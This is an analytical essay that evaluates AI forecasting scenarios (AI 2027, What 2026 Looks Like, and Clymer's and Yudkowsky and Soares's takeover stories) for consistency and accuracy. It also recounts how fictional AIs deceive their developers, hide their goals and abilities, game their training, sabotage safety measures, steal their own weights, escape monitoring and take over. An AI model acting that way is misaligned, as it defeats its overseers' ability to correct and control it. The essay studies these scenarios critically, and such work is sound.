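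The breakthrough in reasoning contributes most to the danger. A model that reasons in text passes itself one token, roughly a word, at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information. A model that passes its internal vectors back to itself could transmit over 1,000 times as much, but people couldn't read them. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "neuralese". As far as they knew when they wrote, no leading company had adopted it, probably because it makes training less efficient. They forecast that better techniques will make it worth using by April 2027. They write that the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if AI systems still reason in mostly honest English when automating research.

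The scenario's account of the race with China is consistent, though the committee has more time than its members think. DeepCent is two months behind and moves at about half OpenBrain's pace, so if OpenBrain stopped altogether, DeepCent would need roughly four months to catch up, or somewhat less if its own AIs sped up its research along the way. A pause of a few weeks would use up only part of the lead. Frightened officials could easily misjudge this, so the scenario doesn't contradict itself, but a single private briefing with the right figures might have changed two votes.

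Changing two committee votes is enough to turn one ending into the other. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown to public pressure and the committee members' own fears, but both are just as strong before the vote to race. An exploratory scenario can leave such a choice open. In a forecast it is a gap, because AI 2027 treats the race as more likely without showing what decides the vote.

*AI 2027* gives figures for factories and power supply, although one newsletter post faults it for leaving both out. For example, OpenBrain's data centres draw 2 gigawatts in late 2025, and converting a tenth of American car factories yields perhaps 100,000 robots a month. The weak point is the speed of conversion. *AI 2027* assumes that factories convert about five times faster than they did in the Second World War because a million superintelligences are in charge, and it calls this a guess.

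### Luck in the slowdown ending

In both endings, someone has to solve alignment within about three months of the vote. In the race ending, Agent-4 has to make its successor loyal to itself. It has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, and it can build copies of itself into the new design. In the slowdown ending, the task falls to OpenBrain's researchers, who start with a few dozen outside experts and a new model, Safer-1, that is also misaligned. They use Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, trusting that they can keep Agent-4 under control.

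In AI 2027, the researchers read Safer-1's reasoning to see how its goals differ from the intended ones, change the training, and repeat this until the goals match. This explains how they might succeed, but not why they succeed by January. The ending also depends on rival executives surrendering their computing power without a court fight, and on nobody on the committee seizing control of the AI for themselves.

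Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that this ending relies on "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and on luck. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for some time to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took longer than a few months, but gave up because they could not make the necessary international politics seem realistic. The race ending needs less luck, but still some. The team thinks it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care about people at least a little, but chose a version that doesn't.

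### How far readers can trace the forecast

Five research supplements accompany the story, covering computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. The takeoff supplement estimates how long each advance would take if only people worked on it, then shortens the estimate to allow for AI's help. If AI makes research 50 times faster, an advance that would take people eight years takes about two months. In AI Futures Project's summary, the speed-up rises from 4 times for a superhuman coder to 2,000 times for superintelligence. This speed-up applies only to work on algorithms, which AI Futures Project estimates accounts for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which grows at its usual rate.

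In its supplements, AI 2027 also describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. It estimates that progress from automated engineering to superintelligence could happen up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

But the supplements don't all show how the team reached its conclusions. According to Lifland, the computing forecast and the list of possible AI goals directly shaped the plot, and the takeoff work affected the spacing of the milestones. Otherwise the timelines and takeoff supplements mainly explained what the team already thought. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, so the team made few changes. Kokotajlo likewise wrote, in a reply under the launch post for *AI 2027*, that the story was mostly finished before METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, published the trend that one of the timeline models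 relies on.

### The shape of the growth curve

AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* predicts in two ways when the superhuman coder will arrive. The simpler method extends METR's trend in "time horizons". A model's 80% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland set the threshold for a superhuman coder at 10 years of work, and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half.

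A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code in mid-2025 and found its structure hard to justify. The forecasters had given about 40% probability to steady exponential growth and another 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings on the second curve is the sum of a geometric series:

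4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, regardless of the AI's initial abilities or how high the forecaster sets the threshold. Past that date, the formula stops giving meaningful numbers.

With a working year of 2,000 hours, going from a 15-minute horizon to Lifland's 10 years takes about 16.3 doublings. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, takes about 52.1. The table shows how long each number of doublings would take, without the model's adjustment for AI speeding up research.

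| Starting time horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

The absurdly weak AI needs more than 13 extra years on the steady curve but eight extra months on the other. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with the 15-nanosecond start and found the same pattern. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

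The result also depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the 15-minute AI would need 51 months instead of 37, and at 15% it would need 28. The original model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run. It also fixed the 15-minute starting point, even though METR had published error bars for that estimate.

The forecasters had little basis in the data for choosing between the curves. METR's figures showed task lengths doubling about every seven months since 2019 and roughly every four months since 2024. Titotal objected that the recent speed-up rested on a few data points and could be a temporary burst or a single step to a faster but steady rate. The forecasters also argued that a superhuman system should eventually have no limit on the length of tasks it can complete. That would be a reason to expect the curve to turn upwards at some point,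 but it doesn't show that the turn has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

Companies now release finished models sooner than they used to, which makes progress look faster than it is. In another of their arguments, the forecasters drew the opposite conclusion and took the shrinking delay as a sign that the trend was steeper than it looked. Suppose one model is finished in January and released seven months later, and the next is finished two years after the first and released after one month. The releases are 18 months apart, but the models were finished 24 months apart.

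### The reply and a replacement model

The AI 2027 team withdrew the argument about release delays. They also admitted that a graph they had posted on social media did not represent a typical run of their model, and agreed that they should perhaps drop RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, from the second method. They defended other choices. When another critic complained that the starting horizon hardly mattered, they replied that medians of 2027 and 2035 are very different results. The median does change, but the curve that produces the early peak still barely depends on what AI can do today.

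The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", forecasts when AI will master RE-Bench and then adds time for the skills the test leaves out. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that forecasters have often tried this and kept finding new gaps after AI closed the old ones. The reply there is that earlier tests were more obviously unlike real work. Both points are fair, but neither gives a way to estimate how many gaps remain.

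Lifland revised the model, adding uncertainty about the 10% figure. According to the AI Futures Project, the changes lengthened his timelines "noticeably but not greatly". In December 2025 the organisation replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which covers both timelines and takeoff. Lifland still adjusted the results using his own judgement. He placed full automation of coding about a year and a half later than the new model's forecast, but AGI, a system that matches top experts, a year and a half earlier. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

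Later versions combine three ways of estimating when AI will automate coding, and each author chooses how to weight them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) accounts for the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement takes effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. It also estimates that real progress is about 70–90% as fast as in the story. Where to set the threshold is still disputed. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that an 80% horizon of about ten years is already superhuman, because an engineer with a 40-year career may spend only a quarter of that time on engineering.

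Titotal's critique damages the case for 2027 more than the story. The model's curves affect when AI automates coding, but not whether Agent-4 would deceive its developers or how a committee would vote. Fixing the model also could not fix the date, because the date did not come from the model. Readers were still right to care about the model, because AI 2027 presented it as part of the research behind the forecast.

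### The most likely year and the median

Many readers thought AI 2027 was predicting that superintelligence would more likely than not arrive by 2027. In November 2025, the authors added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

The most likely year for AGI can be years away from the median, the year by which the chance of AGI reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 30%, and the median is 2029.

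Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the project began and 2028 when the story came out, and Lifland's was 2031. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* lists three forecasts for an earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, with medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033. Two of the three have ranges that run past 2050. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the 2027 date partly because changing it would be annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that AI arrives sooner in it than in about four-fifths of the futures the team could imagine.

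The confusion led newspapers to make misleading comparisons. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists several, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, that compared the old most likely year with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. The *Washington Post* also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median. Neither comparison shows how far the forecast had moved, because each uses two different kinds of figure. The organisation concedes that it had not reported its old medians very prominently, and the year in the scenario's title added to the confusion.

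### What the two endings leave fixed

Both endings of AI 2027 share every event until October 2027, so they rest on the same assumptions about most of the questions that divide experts. In both, existing methods and some help from AI itself are enough to reach human-level AI research, and takeoff lasts less than a year. One company leads the American field, and new abilities spread quickly through the economy and the armed forces. The endings differ in how the leading company and its government respond to warning signs.

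That is a real driving uncertainty, but the decision matters only if alignment is neither too easy nor too hard:

| Time needed to solve alignment | If the committee races | If it slows down for a few months |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Humans keep control | Humans keep control |
| A few months | AI takes over | Humans keep control |
| Several years | AI takes over | AI takes over |

*AI 2027* shows only the middle row. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that most people they have spoken to at leading AI companies expect something like the first row. The team could not write a believable good ending for the third. A reader who sees only the two endings could conclude that a short delay separates disaster from success, but that is true in only one of the three rows.

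The forecasters also considered other uncertainties. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, one group of them set its own date about a year later than the model's, mainly because governments might intervene more, China might invade Taiwan, or a leading company might stumble. In the story, none of these delays the automation of coding. AI Futures Project later explored one of its story's fixed answers in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. This is a useful addition, but readers of the original would not have seen it.

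### Does everything have to go as described?

A common objection to the story is that the disaster depends on a long chain of events all happening as described. Lifland accepts that any specific detail is improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% probability to the particular goals that the AI develops, and said any other specific goals would have been unlikely too. The team tried to get the large features right and filled in the rest because a vague story is hard to argue with. This aim is looser than the "predictive accuracy" stated on the website.

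His reply works for details that have substitutes. The authors suggest that if neuralese never catches on, models might reason in an artificial language or learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Lifland thinks the outcome is already settled once everyone defers to misaligned AI, so the biological weapon hardly matters either. The reply is weaker for events without a substitute. If research speeds up only slightly, people have years to notice and correct their mistakes. If the AI cares even a little about human welfare, it might keep people alive, although they could still lose control. Critics should therefore direct the objection at those few events rather than at the length of the plot.

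### The verdicts

AI 2027 most challenged readers who, in April 2025, thought superhuman AI was decades away. It gave them a detailed route to superhuman AI within three years, with trends and estimates they could dispute. Readers who already expected superhuman AI soon would have found the plot familiar, but some details less so. For example, Agent-4 never tries to escape from its data centre, because it gains more by staying useful, and its successors wait years before they strike.

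| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Race ending: met. Slowdown ending: partly met | The race follows from its premises, but the slowdown depends on a quick solution to alignment whose timing has no clear cause |
| Driving uncertainties | Partly met | The authors name many, but the endings follow up only the response to warning signs |
| Challenge | Readers who expected AI to transform the world soon: partly met. Others: met | The first group had to rethink how a takeover might happen, the second whether one could happen this decade |
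| Traceability | Partly met | Readers can follow much of the reasoning and rerun the timelines model, but the model did not produce the date |
| Differentiation | Partly met | The endings rest on different answers to one important question and share the answers to most others |

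## How What 2026 Looks Like and AI 2027 compare with events

By December 2026, readers could check two AI narratives against events. *What 2026 Looks Like*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, covers 2022 to 2026. The first 20 months of *AI 2027*, a later story with Kokotajlo as lead author, had also passed. Both stories predicted the technology well, and supporters cite that record as a credential. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in the earlier story, then listed several exceptions. Wilson, Kosow and Gaßner, and the more recent writers on scenario quality all left accuracy off their lists of criteria, so it isn't clear what readers can conclude from a good record.

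### The 2021 story

Kokotajlo (2021) wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time, much as his team later did with *AI 2027*. He wanted the most realistic sequence he could manage, but admitted making up much of the detail and expected the world to diverge from the story quickly.

The story begins with chatbots that are fun to talk to but erratic. Companies then train much larger models and learn to get better results by combining many model calls into "bureaucracies", which developers now call agent frameworks. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. Political campaigns and governments use AI to refine their propaganda, and the internet splits into territories with their own censorship. Chatbots learn to talk about their feelings in whatever way their users and makers reward.

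Collier (2026) went through these claims with Kokotajlo in an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, titled *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table compares some of the main claims with events.

| Claim | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within about a year | 2023 | Right, in Collier's view |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China | 2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
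| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, as well as human experts | 2025 | Cicero, an AI, did so in 2022 against people who didn't know what they were playing |
| Developers make models run longer instead of making them bigger | 2025 | Largely right |
| AI assistants do useful work | 2026 | Right, but they trained on coding, maths and web research, not on games |
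| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | 2026 | Too low: Kokotajlo says billions |
| The internet splits into ideological territories | 2026 | This didn't happen |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, covers the first three years more systematically. It extracts 35 predictions and judges 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. (The post's totals give 8 and 6 for the last two groups, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) The share judged right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The post also rates each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a claim with no trend behind it. Every prediction judged plainly wrong was rated at least 3.

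These numbers are less reliable than they look. The evaluator spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. Some of the predictions are as vague as "the hype is building". Graders also disagreed about the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. The evaluator ranked it among the most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

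Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, concludes that the technical forecasts held up while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo relies on the interview and the LessWrong post, so this is another reading of the same evidence rather than a third check. Export controls, which are geopolitical, and chip factories, which are not, are exceptions to the pattern. Nardo's explanation is that people can forecast AI's abilities by extending a trend line, but the same method gives wrong answers about politics. This fits the biggest miss. In 2021 Kokotajlo saw technology companies moderating political speech from the left and assumed that they would do more of it, with AI, until their opponents built a separate internet. Instead, many companies gave up this moderation, and some changed sides.

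Kokotajlo's forecast about AI propaganda is harder to grade. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", but also that the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to as large as he had predicted, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

### How the authors graded AI 2027

Crawford and Wright found only five organisations that revisited their Covid-19 scenarios. The AI Futures Project has revisited *AI 2027* several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted. If an advance took twelve months instead of the predicted six, the multiplier would be 0.5.

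The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted for the scenario's leading company. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

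That figure depends on how they took the average. They grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the predictions one by one gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The gap arises because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose all seven computing predictions score 1, and the other eight, spread evenly over four categories, score 0.5:

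One by one: (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.73

By category: (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.60

Lifland and Kokotajlo chose categories because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is a good reason, and the choice doesn't look self-serving, since it gave them the lower score.

Two other choices show more clearly why it matters that the forecasters graded themselves, since an outside grader might have handled them differently. The first was what to compare with METR's coding time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error but was what readers saw. The second was how to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody can observe directly.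 This metric did badly partly because the forecasters had lowered their own estimate for early 2025. They published their spreadsheet, so readers can try other choices.

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that raised the estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis. The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave the range of 70–90%, but it had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions. Its range therefore isn't fully comparable with February's 65%, and some of the difference may not reflect faster progress.

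Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, although some were easy. For example, *AI 2027*'s account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when it came out. Two of the misses affect the plot. The story puts its leading company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at zero to two months. It also has China centralise its AI research by mid-2026, but Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. Fear of a rival is one of two things that decide the committee's vote in the story, so the forecast has been weakest on the politics that its endings depend on.

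### From a score to a date

Dividing a scenario's timeline by the relative pace of real progress gives a revised forecast. *AI 2027* puts the move from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the move would fall between 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months after publication, or December 2027 to July 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

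Their forecasts got later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The largest shift came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

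Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the rate of progress by 1.7, which *AI 2027* has happening five months later.

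Averaged across many metrics, progress since April 2025 has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted, but one company's current rate of research is estimated to be ahead of the scenario. The rate of research matters more for what happens next in the scenario, but outsiders can't check the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

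The new estimate was a bad result for the project's own model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given a speed-up of that size under a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. The team's later, more careful modelling had placed the speed-up too late, and the story, whose date never came from a model, had also placed it slightly too late.

Most other forecasters did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two had passed $100 billion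 by July. In *AI 2027*, the largest company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but notes that it shows the course its authors thought most likely, which is faster than their median forecast. This limits how much credit they deserve for its accuracy. When forecasts vary widely and progress is fast, the aggressive ones come closest whatever their reasoning. Todd also found that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far.

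### Whether accuracy is a mark of quality

Foresight researchers have good reasons to leave accuracy out of their quality criteria. The futures in an exploratory set exclude one another, so at most one can come true, and an accuracy score would penalise the others for describing alternatives, which is their purpose. A warning can also prevent what it describes. If governments had slowed AI development in 2026 because officials had read *AI 2027*, its score would have fallen. Kosow checks scenarios for consistency instead of comparing them with events.

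Forecasters reply that checkable claims make a story more rigorous. Lifland and Kokotajlo use theirs to measure how far events have departed from the scenario and to correct later forecasts. Kokotajlo told Collier that writing out a possibility in detail can expose plot holes or show that an idea he had dismissed is coherent. In 2021 he complained that authors usually start from an ending and arrange events to reach it. Committing to a checkable figure, such as next year's revenue, makes that harder.

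This is a strong reason to make claims checkable, particularly in a story that aims at prediction, as *AI 2027* does. It isn't a reason to treat accuracy as quality, because making claims checkable disciplines the author during the writing, equally so whether the story's precise numbers later turn out right or wrong.

What accuracy does support is the assumptions behind the claims that came true. Suppose a reader in 2021 considers three futures, and events up to 2026 then prove four times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress. The starting percentages here are invented:

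| Future | Chance in 2021 | Weight after the evidence | Chance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, then AI takeover | 10% | 10 × 4 = 40 | 21% |
| Fast progress, and people keep control | 20% | 20 × 4 = 80 | 42% |
| Slow progress | 70% | 70 × 1 = 70 | 37% |

The chance of a takeover doubles, so ignoring the record would be a mistake. But control is still twice as likely as takeover, because both fast futures include the same training runs, revenues and assistants. The checked claims test whether larger investments keep producing more capable models, whether customers pay for them, and whether chatbots turn into agents. Whether an AI like Agent-4 would hide its aims, and whether officials would keep using it if they suspected that, remain untested. The claims also aren't independent tests, since computing power, revenue and valuations tend to rise together.

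Kokotajlo takes a similar view. When asked how much his record should count in favour of *AI 2027*, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either", and noted that the later story includes more technological transitions.

### The verdicts

*What 2026 Looks Like* was more accurate than its author expected, but that doesn't affect its grades. Its main storyline is consistent, but it doesn't explain a jump in model size. The largest models have about half a trillion parameters in 2023 and nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, yet in 2025 models are "trillions of parameters big already".

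The grade for challenge depends on an ending that Kokotajlo never published. He later explained that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027. He added that many readers who expected transformative AI to be at least 20 years away had probably found the years he did publish reasonable without noticing where they led.

| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Partly met | Each year follows from the last, but the growth in model size between 2024 and 2025 has no explanation |
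| Driving uncertainties | Not met | Kokotajlo admits that he will be wrong, but doesn't identify the open questions that would change the course of events |
| Challenge | Readers who expected AI to transform the world soon: partly met. Others: partly met | The first group met new questions about propaganda and chatbots' views of themselves. The second got an early picture of AI assistants, but not the takeover that Kokotajlo thought would follow |
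| Traceability | Partly met | He gives a source for the falling cost of training and explains his method, but much of the rest is his own guesswork |
| Differentiation | Not met | There is only one story |

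## Sudden takeover stories by Clymer and by Yudkowsky and Soares

Two shorter stories from 2025 describe a takeover by one AI system, and neither includes anything like the committee vote in *AI 2027*. Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote one. The other is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president.

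Both stories are exploratory. Clymer claims in his title only that a takeover might happen, and Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that their scenario "isn't a prediction". Yudkowsky and Soares are much surer of the ending, and argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die.

### The two plots

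*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (Clymer, 2025) starts in early 2025 with AI models that can operate a computer. Their developer uses loops of self-improvement to train a far more powerful successor, U3, which automates the company's research. Some people worry that U3 may be misaligned and that nobody can read its reasoning, but commercial and international competition keeps the project going. U3 does have goals of its own and hides them by cooperating.

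Once it is superintelligent, U3 secretly takes over the company's computers, sabotages the safety measures and spreads copies of itself around the world, including to rival countries. It uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers, then releases engineered diseases that bring down societies everywhere. It works with human collaborators from hidden industrial bases, outpaces the remnants of the world's governments and confines the few survivors.

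In the other story, a company called Galvanic has just trained a model called Sable. The video series AI in Context later retold the story, and its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's description of Sable's abilities. Sable has long-term memory, reasons in vectors instead of English, and performs better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours to work on mathematics problems. Sable works out how to answer them so that the next day's training will strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, still unproven when the book came out, but doesn't because a proof would attract attention.

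Sable then steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody monitors. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the rest of the story. Sable gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic, and improves itself into a superintelligence. It builds microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants, and sends probes into space.

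### What each ending depends on

Both endings need the same four premises, but the writers support them differently.

| Premise | Clymer's story | Sable story |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives the AI harmful goals | Supplied by the plot | Argued in the first part of the book |
| One AI gets far ahead | Supplied by the plot: U3 automates research | Supplied by the plot: an untried training method |
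| People fail to stop it | Explained by competition | Supplied by the plot, and defended on the website |
| It moves faster than people can respond | Assumed in the two-year timetable | Argued for thinking, less so for laboratory work |

Yudkowsky and Soares give a substantive argument that an AI may end up with goals its developers didn't intend. Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave. Training that rewards success also produces something like wanting, as when a chess program protects its queen because that helps it win. But what the AI ends up wanting may match its developers' intentions only in situations like those in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction but left them craving ice cream.

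Kraus replies that no engineer could pause evolution, run tests and change course. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier adds that today's AI systems learn from human writing, and that their bad behaviour has so far had familiar motives. Chatbots, for example, flatter users because flattery keeps users coming back. These objections weaken the claim that training will *always* produce alien goals, but neither rules out that it sometimes will, which is all Clymer's story requires.

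The premise that one AI gets far ahead looks less plausible after 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown unusual skill at cybersecurity, and outside developers hurried to build better harnesses, the software that directs a model's work. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), a Prague company used a much smaller, cheaper model to reproduce the few Mythos abilities that outsiders could verify. Another group matched Fable, a newer Anthropic model, with several cheaper models working together. Both groups, though, were trying to match models that Anthropic had announced. U3 and Sable hide their abilities, so nobody in the stories knows there is anything to catch up with.

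On speed, Yudkowsky and Soares give figures. Sable thinks 100 vectors a second on each of its processors, and sixteen hours is 57,600 seconds:

100 × 200,000 × 57,600 ≈ 1.15 trillion vectors

If a vector counts as one word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 16,000 years to think as much. (The book rounds the total down to a trillion and gets 14,000.) This is a good reason to expect fast planning, but experiments take time even for a fast thinker. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would rely on simulations and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could save a lot of time, but doubts that it would make inventions like the microscopic factories easy, especially for an AI only moderately beyond human ability. Sable starts its pandemic before it becomes a superintelligence, with help from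 a version of itself that it specialised in biomedicine.

Collier also objects that the Sable chapters depend on a fast takeoff, which gets only two sentences of explanation in the introduction. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply, points out that Sable can't improve itself much until well after people have lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares also write in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an especially slow version of events. This answers the objection for the period after the escape, but the story still needs a sudden jump in capability before it. Galvanic tries a new training method and gets an AI so far beyond earlier models that safeguards tested on those models fail. If AI had improved in smaller steps, a weaker model might well have set off an alarm or failed in an escape attempt first.

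The jump doesn't have to come from the inventions in the book. In AI in Context's retelling, Sable reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies, but the takeover still happens. The retelling is also fiction, so it shows only that the plot doesn't need those inventions.

### How the people behave

People in takeover stories often fail to notice anything, or all make the same mistake. If the plot requires everyone to be careless, and nothing in the story makes them careless, then it depends on an event without a cause.

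Clymer's story mostly avoids this. His characters see warning signs and ignore them because they fear losing to competitors. Later, some fight a war because of false evidence, some help U3 and some resist it. His plot is less convincing when U3 spreads to rival countries. A government that obtains a foreign AI has strong reasons to search it for sabotage, so Clymer needs to explain why no search succeeds. U3's superior intelligence could explain this, but an author can use it to explain almost anything.

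Yudkowsky and Soares defend both how careful and how careless they made Galvanic. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they put the company at the more paranoid end of the industry, so that readers can't blame the takeover on a cartoonishly reckless developer. Galvanic has other AIs supervise Sable and sets traps to tempt it into misbehaving. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they call the carelessness of Galvanic and of humanity "one of the weakest points in the story". A sufficiently cautious company would have shut Sable down at the first warning signs and then stopped trying. The two positions are compatible, because a company can be more careful than its competitors and still not careful enough.

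They also argue that the most reckless company matters most. If three companies refuse to build superintelligence and a fourth goes ahead, it still gets built. If each of the four independently has an 80% chance of stopping when it sees warning signs, the chance that all four stop is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. This is a strong argument for expecting somebody to be careless, and also an argument for laws, since the companies no longer decide independently when one rule binds them all.

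The argument explains why somebody might build Sable, but not why everyone else fails to notice it. Kraus finds the rest of the world implausibly passive. In the story, there is no meaningful AI regulation, intelligence agencies that detect Sable's cyberattacks always blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. One agency could easily make that mistake once, but for all of them to keep making it in a world whose AI can do research mathematics, the story would need a further cause, such as false evidence good enough to fool governments that don't trust one another.

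The book also sketches a version with more alert people. In a passage that *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes, officials debate whether to build a smarter AI. Those who want to wait may win, but then foreign spies steal a copy and less cautious people run it. This version is more believable than the main plot because people disagree and each step has a motive. But at a few sentences, it is too short to explain why the delay achieves nothing or why the spies' government is no more careful.

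### Is the outcome easier to predict than the path?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept, as Lifland does for *AI 2027*, that any one detailed path is unlikely, but they argue that many paths lead to the same outcome. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they chose the Sable plot because it was plausible and easy to write, and they list three other ways the story could start. There might be a breakthrough in how AI learns. Progress might stall for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. Or AI might improve gradually, with people patching each problem, until one day the AIs are collectively able to push humanity aside.

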